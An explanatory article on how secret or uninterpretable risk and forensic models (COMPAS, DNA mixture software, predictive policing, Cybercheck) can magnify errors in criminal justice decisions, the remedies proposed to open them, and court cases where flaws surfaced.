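# How opaque models can magnify errors in high-stakes decisions, and the methods proposed to make them transparent

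## What a black box is and where it is used to decide about people

A predictive model is a formula that takes facts about a case and returns a forecast. Given a defendant's age and criminal record, for instance, it might return a 20 percent chance of a new arrest within two years. People write some of these formulas by hand, while machine-learning programs build others from patterns they find in records of past cases. According to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), courts, police forces, hospitals, public agencies, landlords, employers and insurers use both kinds.

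A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its prediction. Critics object most strongly to black boxes in high-stakes decisions, those that can seriously affect someone's liberty, health or livelihood. They object to the secrecy, and they also argue that the same mistakes do more damage in an opaque model than in a transparent one.

### Two kinds of black box

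In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

Facial recognition software is often a black box because it is so complicated. Much of it relies on a deep neural network, which passes the numbers that make up an image through a long chain of functions, each working on the output of the one before. Even if the developer published every number in the network, a reader would not learn why it matched one face and not another. COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending, is a black box because the company that sells it keeps part of its formula secret, though the formula appears to be fairly simple.

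A model can be both secret and too complex to understand, and these problems have different remedies. A court order to disclose the formula would reveal how COMPAS works but would help much less with a neural network. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, therefore call a model transparent if its owner shares the formula, and interpretable if people can understand how the formula reaches a result. Even hand-written rules are not always interpretable. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, point out that a benefits system may contain thousands of intersecting rules that are each readable but together are more than a person can hold in mind.

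Opacity also depends on who is looking. The engineers at the company can read the COMPAS weights, while the judge and the defendant cannot.

### The main uses in criminal justice

Risk assessment tools score how likely a person is to be rearrested, reconvicted or absent from court. They date back to at least 1928, and officials now consult them on bail, sentencing, prison programmes and parole. They appeal partly because a judge's unaided guess can be biased and can't be inspected either. Garrett and Rudin count many hundreds of such tools and note that the vast majority are *not* black boxes, since government agencies developed them and set out how each factor counts. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, uses nine factors that an official can score on a short worksheet. A readable tool may still be a poor one. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, examined questionnaires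 and scoresheets and found that several widely used instruments score a defendant's abstract beliefs, friends and family relationships, a practice Karp calls empirically unsound.

Most facial recognition software is a black box. It locates a face in an image, converts it into a string of measurements (a "faceprint") and searches a database for similar ones. The FBI runs hundreds of thousands of searches a year, many of them for local police. Officers usually treat a match as a lead, so juries seldom hear about the search. In one New York case that Garrett and Rudin describe, the software returned a single possible match for a man filmed stealing packages. A detective compared the two pictures and decided the matched man was the culprit, and prosecutors never offered the search as evidence.

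Courts hear evidence produced by DNA mixture software. A swab from a doorknob or a gun may hold DNA from several people, so the laboratory cannot read a single profile directly from it. The software, known as probabilistic genotyping, typically calculates how much more probable the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if some unknown person had. In 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers considered the approach promising, but validated only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. Developers have often refused to show defendants the code, arguing that it is a trade secret, and courts have often sided with them.

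Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, or sometimes who will be involved, and commanders use the forecasts to direct patrols. The software affects individuals indirectly, which makes its errors hard to trace. Studies have found mixed results, and Los Angeles dropped its programme in 2020, saying the information was not worth the cost.

These uses continue. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System*, a web page the American nonprofit updated in November 2026, describes AI at almost every stage of the system, with facial recognition now used alongside software that summarises court documents and therapy chatbots on prison tablets. The older risk tools also remain. Nebraska's legislature ordered a review of them in 2024, and the resulting *Risk Assessment Study* (Welch, 2025) covers tools used by the state's prisons department,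 parole board and probation office.

### COMPAS

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the most studied tool in this debate. The company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it in the late 1990s. An official fills in the assessment from the person's criminal file and an interview, and the software produces one set of scores for risk and another for needs, such as housing or drug treatment. The needs scores help staff plan supervision.

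Sources disagree about how much information goes into the risk score. Rudin writes that the computation requires more than 130 factors. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical study, equivant objects that most of the 137 items measure needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Both figures can mislead. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which the company published under its earlier name, Northpointe, lists 25 questionnaire items behind the score for general recidivism (reoffending of any sort) and 28 behind the score for violent recidivism. The company's count is lower because several of its inputs are scales that each combine multiple answers.

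For violent recidivism, the guide gives the form of the calculation:

Risk score = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × problems with work and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Noncompliance means failures under earlier supervision. Each w is a weight that sets how much an item counts. The guide does not give the values, but it includes an example of how strongly they can affect the score. A man of 51 with several arrests for assault and other violence, but a first arrest at 33 and no trouble with work or supervision, scores a low 3 out of 10. If the same man were 25 and first arrested at 16, his score would be 8.

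The figures 3 and 8 are ranks. The software compares the person's raw score with those of a norm group, a large sample of other offenders, and reports which tenth of the group the person falls into. Ranks 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The agency chooses the norm group, and the guide acknowledges that a low rank within a very violent group need not mean a low risk of violence. The calculation leaves out the current offence because the company found that it did not help to predict violence in general. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the seriousness of the crime will combine the two differently from one who assumes that it does not.

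Judges see the COMPAS result as a chart. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court describes three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, in an assessment attached to the presentence report. Michigan's corrections department also built COMPAS into its presentence reports, according to its *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017). All three of Eric Loomis's bars were high. The prosecutor cited them, and the sentencing judge mentioned the assessment among the reasons for refusing probation, although the presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. An expert witness for Loomis later testified that the court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

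COMPAS is secret but not very complicated. According to Rudin, experts designed it without any standard machine learning method, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it. The 2012 guide describes the risk scales as linear equations, in which each extra year of age always counts the same, while Rudin writes that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Publishing the weights would probably settle this disagreement quickly.

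The company has since moved some way in that direction. By 2024 it was selling standard COMPAS alongside a revised version, COMPAS-R. In *Risk Needs Assessments*, equivant advertises COMPAS-R as having fewer items and "point-additive, transparent" scoring. Customers had asked for weights that were clear and easy to explain, according to equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*. Equivant is promising this transparency to the agencies that buy the tool, and defendants may still be unable to see the points. Most of the published research and litigation concerns the older version.

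### How to count a model's errors

A risk tool can be wrong in two ways, and the rest of the debate depends on distinguishing them. In a hypothetical example, a tool rates each of 100 people as high or low risk, and they are then followed for two years.

| | Rated high risk | Rated low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Did not reoffend | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

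The false positive rate is the share of people rated high risk among those who did not reoffend, here 15 of 60, or 25 percent. A court might lock these 15 people up needlessly. The false negative rate is the share rated low risk among those who did reoffend, here 12 of 40, or 30 percent. Of the 43 people rated high risk, 15, or about 35 percent, did not reoffend. This percentage differs from the false positive rate because it divides the same 15 people by everyone rated high risk instead of everyone who did not reoffend. Much of the argument about COMPAS is over which percentage matters.

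Both rates depend on where the agency draws the line between high and low risk. Raising the line means that fewer people who would not reoffend are jailed and more who would are released. To measure how well a model ranks people regardless of where the line is, researchers use the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

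The table gives 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. In 28 × 45 = 1,260 of them, the reoffender has the higher rating. In another 960, both people have the same rating, and each of these ties counts as half, which adds 480. The AUC is therefore 1,740 ÷ 2,400, or 0.725.

Real tools do about as well as this invented one. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* reports AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 across several states and outcomes, and describes values from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied probation cases from 2009 and found an AUC of 0.71. The rearrest rate was 16.9 percent for people rated low risk, 32.7 percent for those rated medium risk and 53.8 percent for those rated high risk. The scores help predict rearrest, but nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest, so even a tool that works as its maker intends will be wrong about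 many people.

### The claim to be tested, and four ways to open the box

A black box *amplifies* an error when the error does more harm than it would have done had the same model been open to inspection. Suppose a clerk types someone else's arrests into a defendant's file, the risk score rises from 6 to 8, and the judge orders detention. With an open model, the defence lawyer might have seen how much those arrests counted, checked them and had the score corrected before the hearing. But if the lawyer would never have looked, the harm would have been the same with an open model, and the black box has only hidden the error.

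A list of mistakes made by black boxes cannot by itself prove that opacity magnifies errors, because open models make mistakes too. The evidence has to bear on whether somebody would have found the error if the model had been open, and whether finding it would have changed the decision or stopped the error from reaching more people. Garrett and Rudin argue that openness would often help, because criminal records are full of errors that come to light only when people can see how a model uses them. They also call it a myth, at least for data such as ages and arrest counts, that complicated models are more accurate and that opening the box would therefore mean accepting more errors.

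The proposed remedies fall into four families:

- **Disclosure of code and data** gives defendants, experts or the public the formula itself, and sometimes the records behind it.
- **Outside audit** leaves the box closed and studies its inputs and outputs, as Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, did when they reported racial bias in COMPAS scores for the news organisation ProPublica.
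- **Interpretable models** replace the black box with a formula that people can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points table.
- **Post-hoc explanation** keeps the black box and adds a separate method that produces an account of its output afterwards, for example by fitting a simpler model to its predictions.

Disclosure addresses secrecy but does little to make a complex model easier to understand. Post-hoc explanations are meant to help with this, but their value depends on faithfulness, which is how closely they match what the model computes. Rudin gives the example of a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions by using race. The defendant would then receive an explanation based on race, which the original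 model never used.

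## Theory: how hiding an error can make it larger

The harm an error does depends on how often it occurs, how far it moves the decision, how many people it affects and how long it lasts before someone corrects it. A complicated model can produce more errors and a widely sold one can affect more people, whether or not anyone can inspect them. Opacity mainly delays correction. Rudin blames black boxes for several kinds of harm, and other researchers have added more. In each case, an open model with the same flaw might do some of the same damage, and publishing the model might not stop it.

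### Typing errors on long forms

People type many of the facts behind a risk score by hand, and they make mistakes. Rudin calculates that if 1 percent of entries are wrong, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain at least one error. If mistakes occur independently, the share is about 73 percent, because the chance that all 130 entries are correct is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 percent. On a three-item form, the share is 3 percent. Only about 37 percent of 130-item forms would have two or more errors, so Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) overstate the problem when they suggest, in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, that a 1 percent error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form.

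The figure of 130 is also too high for a COMPAS risk score, because most of the questionnaire measures needs rather than risk. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accepted in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a later reply to critics, that the score for violent recidivism uses at most 26 of the items. The company's count of six is too low as a count of items, because several of the six are scales that each combine multiple items.

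| Items | What the number describes | Forms with at least one error | Average errors per form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A very short form | 3% | 0.03 |
| 6 | COMPAS risk inputs, by the company's count | 6% | 0.06 |
| 26 | COMPAS violence score, by the later count | 23% | 0.26 |
| 130 | Nearly the whole COMPAS questionnaire | 73% | 1.3 |

More errors do not necessarily mean more harm, because one item among 130 usually affects the score less than one among three. Suppose that every item counts equally and that a mistake moves an item from one end of its scale to the other. Each mistake then shifts the 130-item score by 1/130 of its range and the three-item score by a third. Long forms average 1.3 mistakes and short ones 0.03, so the average shift is 1 percent of the range for both. The short form's errors affect fewer people, but each error is larger.

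COMPAS does not appear to weight its items equally. In the company's own example, changing a man's age and his age at first arrest moved his violence score from 3 to 8. A lawyer who knows the weights can check the most heavily weighted entries first and recalculate the score if one is wrong. Without the weights, the lawyer has to check every entry and can't show that a mistake affected the score. The prisoner Glenn Rodriguez had this problem when he challenged his COMPAS form. Opacity therefore makes it harder to find and correct any errors that the form's length has already caused.

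Secrecy also makes it hard to learn how common such mistakes are. In records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found people who had the lowest possible COMPAS score despite long or serious criminal histories, including one man whose history included cocaine trafficking and felony battery. According to the published equation, only the two age entries can lower a score, so the researchers suspect that someone entered other facts wrongly or left them out. They could not confirm this without the formula, and they acknowledge that their own data may contain errors.

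Disclosure lets people catch a mistake, but someone still has to check for it. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system that Rudin and colleagues describe as transparent. The court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. The defence has little reason to question a score that is too low, so the prosecutor or the court has to notice this kind of error.

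### Facts that a judge counts twice or not at all

A judge who wrongly believes that a COMPAS score accounts for the current offence may ignore the seriousness of the crime when assessing risk. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and treat a long list of arrests as a reason for detention on top of a high score, even though the arrests have already raised that score.

A list of the inputs would be enough to prevent both mistakes, but the judge also needs the weights to work out how a new fact should change the score. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has joined a new drug treatment programme that is not in the database. If an open tool adds one point for each earlier arrest, a judge who thinks the programme offsets about two arrests can subtract two points. With a closed tool, the judge does not know what a point stands for and so cannot tell how many to subtract.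 Rudin and colleagues argue that such a judge will either ignore the score and rely on unaided judgment, or follow it more or less as it stands. If the judge follows it, a score that officials call advisory in effect determines the decision.

The COMPAS example also shows that disclosure helps only if the information reaches the courtroom, for instance as a line printed beside the score. The company's guide lists the inputs to the risk scores, so a judge could already learn that the current offence is not among them.

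A human reviewer may still catch an error without understanding the model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes an opaque program that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard reviews the video first, the guard sees that the person has no weapon and disregards the flag. If the same program controls an autonomous weapon, nobody may be able to stop it. The guard can catch the error because the video is evidence independent of the program. A judge cannot observe what a defendant will do next year, and so depends more on knowing how a risk score was produced.

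### Explanations that can fail as well

When people cannot follow a model, its owner may add a second model to explain it. Rudin points out that anyone looking for a fault then has two models to check. The second model's explanation may misdescribe a sound prediction or make a poor prediction look well founded.

Outsiders who investigate a black box also have to build a second model, which can itself be wrong. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to COMPAS scores from Broward County and reported that Black defendants received higher scores after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. Its model assumed that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount, as the equation in the COMPAS developer's guide also implies.

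Rudin and colleagues tested the equation on people whose current arrest was their first and whose records showed no other criminal history. Most of these people should have the lowest possible values on everything except age, so if the equation were right, the lowest scores at each age would fall on a straight line. Instead, the line bent at ages 33 and 50. The raw score for general recidivism dropped by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

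Rudin and colleagues subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race improved the predictions very little, so they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. The company replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners, which they took as a sign that the formula may use age nonlinearly. Their reconstruction is also a separate model from COMPAS, built without the answers on work, education or drug use. ProPublica's other finding, that false positive rates differ by race, does not depend on the disputed assumption.

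This mechanism depends more on opacity than the others do, because nobody needs to reconstruct a formula they can read. Publishing the formula would be enough to prevent it with COMPAS, but not with a neural network.

### Makers who do not pay for mistakes

A mistake in a score may keep a prisoner locked up for extra years, while the company that designed the tool loses nothing. Rudin compares this with the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. A seller can also profit from complexity, because competitors could easily copy a simple formula.

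The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe the same problem from the buyer's side. Sellers know more about how well their tools work than the agencies that buy them, and few tools are properly evaluated before use. The United States requires trials for new medicines but had no similar rule for algorithms when they wrote. Agencies can end up with tools that predict the wrong thing. For example, some agencies assign places on social programmes to the people most likely to commit a crime, when they need to know who would benefit most. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin adds that developers settle questions about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment without any law to guide them, and that their interests differ from the public's.

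These weak incentives exist even without secrecy, because a government office that builds an open tool does not bear the harm when an error lengthens a prison sentence. But secrecy removes one source of pressure, which is criticism from people who neither sell nor buy the tool. The makers of COMPAS say that every agency using their instruments has full access to the variables, logic and scoring. If so, the tool is closed mainly to defendants and independent researchers, who have the strongest reasons to look for faults.

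Outsiders can sometimes spot an error without seeing the model. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from a company called BreezoMeter that described the air quality as good, while several other models rated it dangerous and residents were finding ash on their cars. People could see that the ratings were wrong, but Rudin writes that the public will never learn why.

Courts often lack this kind of check. If a judge detains someone whom a tool rated as high risk, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the *selective labels* problem. Researchers can partly work around it for groups by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who handle similar cases. But a detainee can't prove the forecast wrong by behaving well outside, so the score itself is the main thing left to examine.

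### One flaw in many courts

A flaw in a widely used scoring product affects more people than one judge's bad habits do, because it reaches everyone the product scores. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that places with over 66 million people in total, including all of Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, use the Public Safety Assessment. In Kentucky, actual crime rates differed by race among people with the same predicted risk, sometimes in favour of white defendants and sometimes in favour of Black defendants.

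The Public Safety Assessment is an open tool, so openness does not prevent a flaw from spreading. The best-known theoretical work on the subject does not depend on secrecy either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), models employers choosing from the same pool of applicants. It shows that they can make worse hires overall when they share one algorithm than when each uses its own less accurate method, because applicants judged by a shared algorithm get no independent second assessment.

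Opacity affects how quickly people find a shared flaw and whether other users learn of it. Suppose that 50 courts use the same flawed tool and that each has a 2 percent chance of noticing the flaw in a given year. If the formula is public and courts share what they find, the chance that they all learn of the flaw within the year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If each court keeps its discovery to itself, or cannot tell whether another court's problem applies to its own version, its chance remains 2 percent. The seller could achieve much of the same effect by warning every customer, but only if it is willing to announce a fault in its own product.

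### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software forecasts crime from police records, and police record more crime in the places they patrol. A forecast can therefore help produce the data that later seem to confirm it. For example, suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If a patrol goes each day to the district with the higher count and records one offence there, the counts after 100 days are 160 and 40. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60 to 80 percent, although the two districts still have equal crime.

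Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated such a loop with drug crime records from Oakland, California. They used an algorithm from the company PredPol that raises its forecast for a small area after each crime recorded there, with the increase fading over time. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, while survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra records back in. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the areas the algorithm had already targeted.

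#### When a loop runs away

A patrol that always goes to the district with the higher count is an extreme case. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a milder rule in which the chance of visiting a district equals its share of the records. They modelled the records as balls of two colours in an urn, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

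When the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, the distribution has a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The police never learn that the true split is even, but under this rule the original error persists without growing on average.

Unequal crime rates change the result. Write n for the number of balls of each colour and λ for the chance that a visit uncovers a crime. The chance that the next ball added belongs to district A is:

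n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Each district's count grows in proportion to its size, like savings in two accounts with different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the two districts' rates are 10 and 11 percent, all patrols end up in the 11 percent district. The theorem does not cover how long this takes. If the police keep every record and patrols start evenly split, the 11 percent district would receive 90 percent of them only after the other district's count had grown to more than three billion times its starting size.

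The process is much faster when the software drops old records, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug crime, giving each record a 1 percent chance of being removed per round. The neighbourhood with more estimated drug use should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share in the simulation moved towards 100 percent.

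Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people can report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose that the software gives equal weight to calls and to patrol discoveries. In the long run, the busier neighbourhood's share of patrols, x, must match its share of new records:

x = 3.69(1 + x) ÷ [3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x)]

Here 3.69 and 2.82 are the estimated daily drug offences in the two neighbourhoods. The solution is about 60 percent, close to the correct 57 percent. This result assumes that calls reflect the true amount of crime, which the researchers doubt. PredPol's actual algorithm also still seemed prone to runaway feedback in their simulations when they included reported crimes.

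#### Evidence from Los Angeles

The type of crime therefore matters a great deal. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Critics of the study also objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. HRDAG, the research group behind the study, answers in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

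*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions that found no sign of racial bias from the software. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to target for burglary, car theft and theft from cars. A random draw decided whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose the areas, and the officers did not know which. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

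Brantingham and Mohler had also helped write the paper that introduced the algorithm, but the random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong. It is less informative about feedback because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions, so a slow drift in the crime records would have affected both and would not have shown up in the comparison. The researchers say pessimism may be warranted if forecasts rely on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

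#### What secrecy adds to a loop

Publishing the algorithm did not prevent the feedback loop in Oakland. PredPol had described its method in a journal, which is how Lum and Isaac were able to run it. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that Lum found nothing wrong with the algorithm itself, because it reproduced the patterns in the data as designed. But The Markup (2021) attributes the shortage of independent reviews of predictive policing to the companies' failure to release raw data.

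Ensign and colleagues also devised a correction that treats the model as a black box and needs only a record of where patrols went and which crimes they discovered. If police spend 90 percent of their days in district A and the rest in district B, they should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. Suppose each day's visit has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a crime in either district. In 1,000 days the police discover about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After filtering, they keep about 9 from each, which matches the districts' equal crime rates.

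Opacity can still help a feedback loop persist. Lum and Isaac note that people could expect a police chief to justify repeatedly sending patrols to the same streets. Software that few people understand makes the same decision look scientific and shifts responsibility away from the chief. A commander who understood that the software's map partly reflects last month's patrols would have a reason to question it.

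### The objection that judges are black boxes too

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) for the view that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard, because people explain their own decisions poorly too. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the human brain "the ultimate black box" and collect evidence that it can work badly in court. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. In Louisiana, judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. In New Jersey, judges' predictions of which of 960 defendants would reoffend had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what happened over the next 20 years.

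Müller replies that people are asking for justification, not complete transparency, and that courts already demand much of it. A judge can give reasons that a higher court can review, even if the stated reasons are not always the real ones. Rudin and colleagues accept much of the objection. They think judges who decide without data are more biased and less consistent than a good risk score, and they want courts to keep using scores. But they object to adding a secret formula to the decision of a judge, who is already a black box.

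The evidence about judges supports using statistical tools but not keeping them closed, because comparing a tool with unaided judges doesn't test whether the tool would do less harm if it were open.

### The objection that accuracy matters more

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that if careful tests show a model is accurate, also demanding an explanation may deprive patients of a better tool. Explanations can also give people false confidence that they understand the causes of a disease.

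This argument is strongest where someone has tested the model in the equivalent of a drug trial. Many criminal justice tools have had no such test, and the selective labels problem makes one hard to run. A test can also miss a flaw that is present in the test data. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in some images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. The network could score well at hospitals where the word happened to correlate with illness, then fail at a hospital with different equipment.

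Even a good test measures only average accuracy. A trial may prove that a drug works, but not that the pharmacist put the right pills in a particular bottle. Similarly, a well-tested risk tool will give the wrong score to someone whose file contains another person's arrests. London's argument also assumes that making a model transparent reduces its accuracy, which Rudin disputes for most data of the kind that courts use.

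### The objection that the tools are badly built

Ludwig and Mullainathan trace most failures to what they call "shoddy construction". Many tools, for instance, predict a single outcome when the decision involves several. A forecast of rearrest suits a bail hearing fairly well, because the judge's main task is to assess risk. It suits sentencing less well, because judges also consider blame and remorse, and publishing the formula would not fix that mismatch.

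Their own work in New York City suggests how much a tool's design can achieve. Under the city's old pretrial tool, 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants were recommended for release. Under the tool they helped build, the figures were 83.9 and 83.5 percent. Much of the overall increase came from a new threshold, which the city based on estimates of how many more people it could release without more of them missing court. Judges did not always follow the recommendations, and their decisions left a 3-percentage-point gap in favour of white defendants.

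However, the New York tool is not a black box to its users, because it presents its machine-learned result as a weighted sum of factors so that people can interpret it. Ludwig and Mullainathan's wider argument also allows that opacity can be a cause. They say bad tools stay in use partly because buyers cannot tell them from good ones, and secrecy makes that harder. They believe biased algorithms are easier to find and fix than biased people, but only if investigators have access to the algorithms.

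## Case records: errors found when a system was challenged or opened

Investigators have sometimes gained access to a closed system or proved from outside that its output was wrong. Court files and press reports record how long these errors lasted and what it took to expose them. It is harder to establish whether an open system would have done less harm, and the answer varies widely from case to case.

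### One answer on a parole form

Glenn Rodriguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery at a car dealership in which an employee died. A court convicted him of second-degree murder. When he came before New York's parole board in July 2016, he had served about 26 years, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction, and had a job and a home waiting for him. The board refused to release him, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct." The lawyer Rebecca Wexler tells his story in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017).

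The misconduct score is separate from the COMPAS scores for recidivism. New York's version used the prisoner's official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues." Rodriguez's evaluator had ticked yes.

Rodriguez could see that the answer was wrong, but he could not tell whether it mattered, because the company kept the weights secret. He worked it out by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Then staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer, from yes to no, and the man's score fell from 8 to 1.

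In September 2016 a rehabilitation coordinator at the prison wrote to Rodriguez that the answer should change and that the old assessment should not go to his next hearing. Nobody produced a new one, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he went before the board with the same high score, and this time the commissioners granted him parole.

If the first panel would have released him with a low score, the wrong answer kept Rodriguez in prison about six months longer. With published weights, he could have calculated the correct score and taken it to the hearing. But secrecy explains only part of the harm to him, because he would still have had to notice the mistake in time, and the prison left the score uncorrected for months after he had shown how much the answer changed it.

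The design of the form provides a stronger argument against secrecy. Rodriguez found that some prisoners who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no". One official's impression could apparently outweigh the disciplinary record. Anyone who could see the weights could have spotted this at once, and the flaw may have affected many other prisoners. The evidence is thin, consisting only of the few forms that fellow prisoners showed him, but outsiders could not get better evidence while the formula was secret.

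### A DNA program that a judge opened

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner used public money to write the Forensic Statistical Tool, software for analyzing DNA mixtures. It began using the tool in criminal cases in 2011 and argued for years that the source code was privileged. Courts accepted this claim, which Wexler calls absurd because a government office has no competitors.

In June 2016 the federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the office to give the code to the defence. Washington Monthly reports that expert witnesses soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors. In some cases the function dropped part of the genetic data from the calculation. According to Garrett and Rudin, the disclosure raised several concerns about accuracy, and the office later stopped using the software.

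A state judge went further in *People v. Thompson* (2019), ruling that relying on this evidence was an error and suggesting a review of any convictions that resulted from it. The judge objected that no independent expert could examine the "black box" and cited estimates that the chance of an incorrect conclusion exceeded 50 percent for samples with four or more contributors. This figure covers only samples above the presidential science advisers' three-person limit, so it is not the tool's overall error rate.

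The Forensic Statistical Tool allows an unusually direct comparison between closed and open code, because the court order changed only who could read it. Outside experts could not examine the code for about five years, and they quickly found a problem once they could. If the code had been open from the start, a defence expert might well have raised the problem in one of the first cases, before the laboratory used the tool in later ones.

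The size of the harm is much less certain. To learn how many results a questionable function changed, and by how much, someone would have to recalculate the old cases with and without it. A small change in the statistic might make no difference to a jury that also heard strong evidence of other kinds.

When a judge refuses access to a program's code, defense experts cannot check it for errors. Michael Robinson faced the death penalty in Pennsylvania after a commercial program, TrueAllele, matched his DNA to a bandanna found near the scene of two murders. He asked for the code in 2016, but the judge refused, partly because the developer had warned that disclosure could put him out of business and might have declined to testify for the prosecution. A jury acquitted Robinson in February 2017 despite the match, though the verdict does not prove that the software was wrong.

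The TrueAllele developer's fear that disclosing its source code would be ruinous looks exaggerated. STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, lets defendants examine its source code under a protective order, a court order that restricts how they can use it. STRmix's makers claimed 54 percent of the American market in 2017. Its developer, John Buckleton, told Wexler that the business depends more on training and support than on the code.

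### Cybercheck and the algorithms that prosecutors could not get

Cybercheck is a private tool for law enforcement that looks for traces of people online, such as an email account connecting to a wireless access point. It links these traces to a suspect, and its reports place the suspect's "cyber profile" near a crime scene at a certain time. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that police had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases in 40 states by 2023, and that it helped send one man to prison for life.

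In May 2023 prosecutors in Summit County, Ohio, gave a murder defendant a Cybercheck report that put his profile near the scene around the time of the killing. His lawyers asked for the software, the data behind the report's accuracy figures and a list of the cases in which Cybercheck's creator, Adam Mosher, had testified as an expert. Prosecutors said they could supply everything except the algorithms, which they did not have and could not obtain. The trial judge tried to reproduce the report's findings with Google searches, then excluded the evidence. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed this decision in *State v. Rankin* (2024) because a trial judge may not privately investigate the facts.

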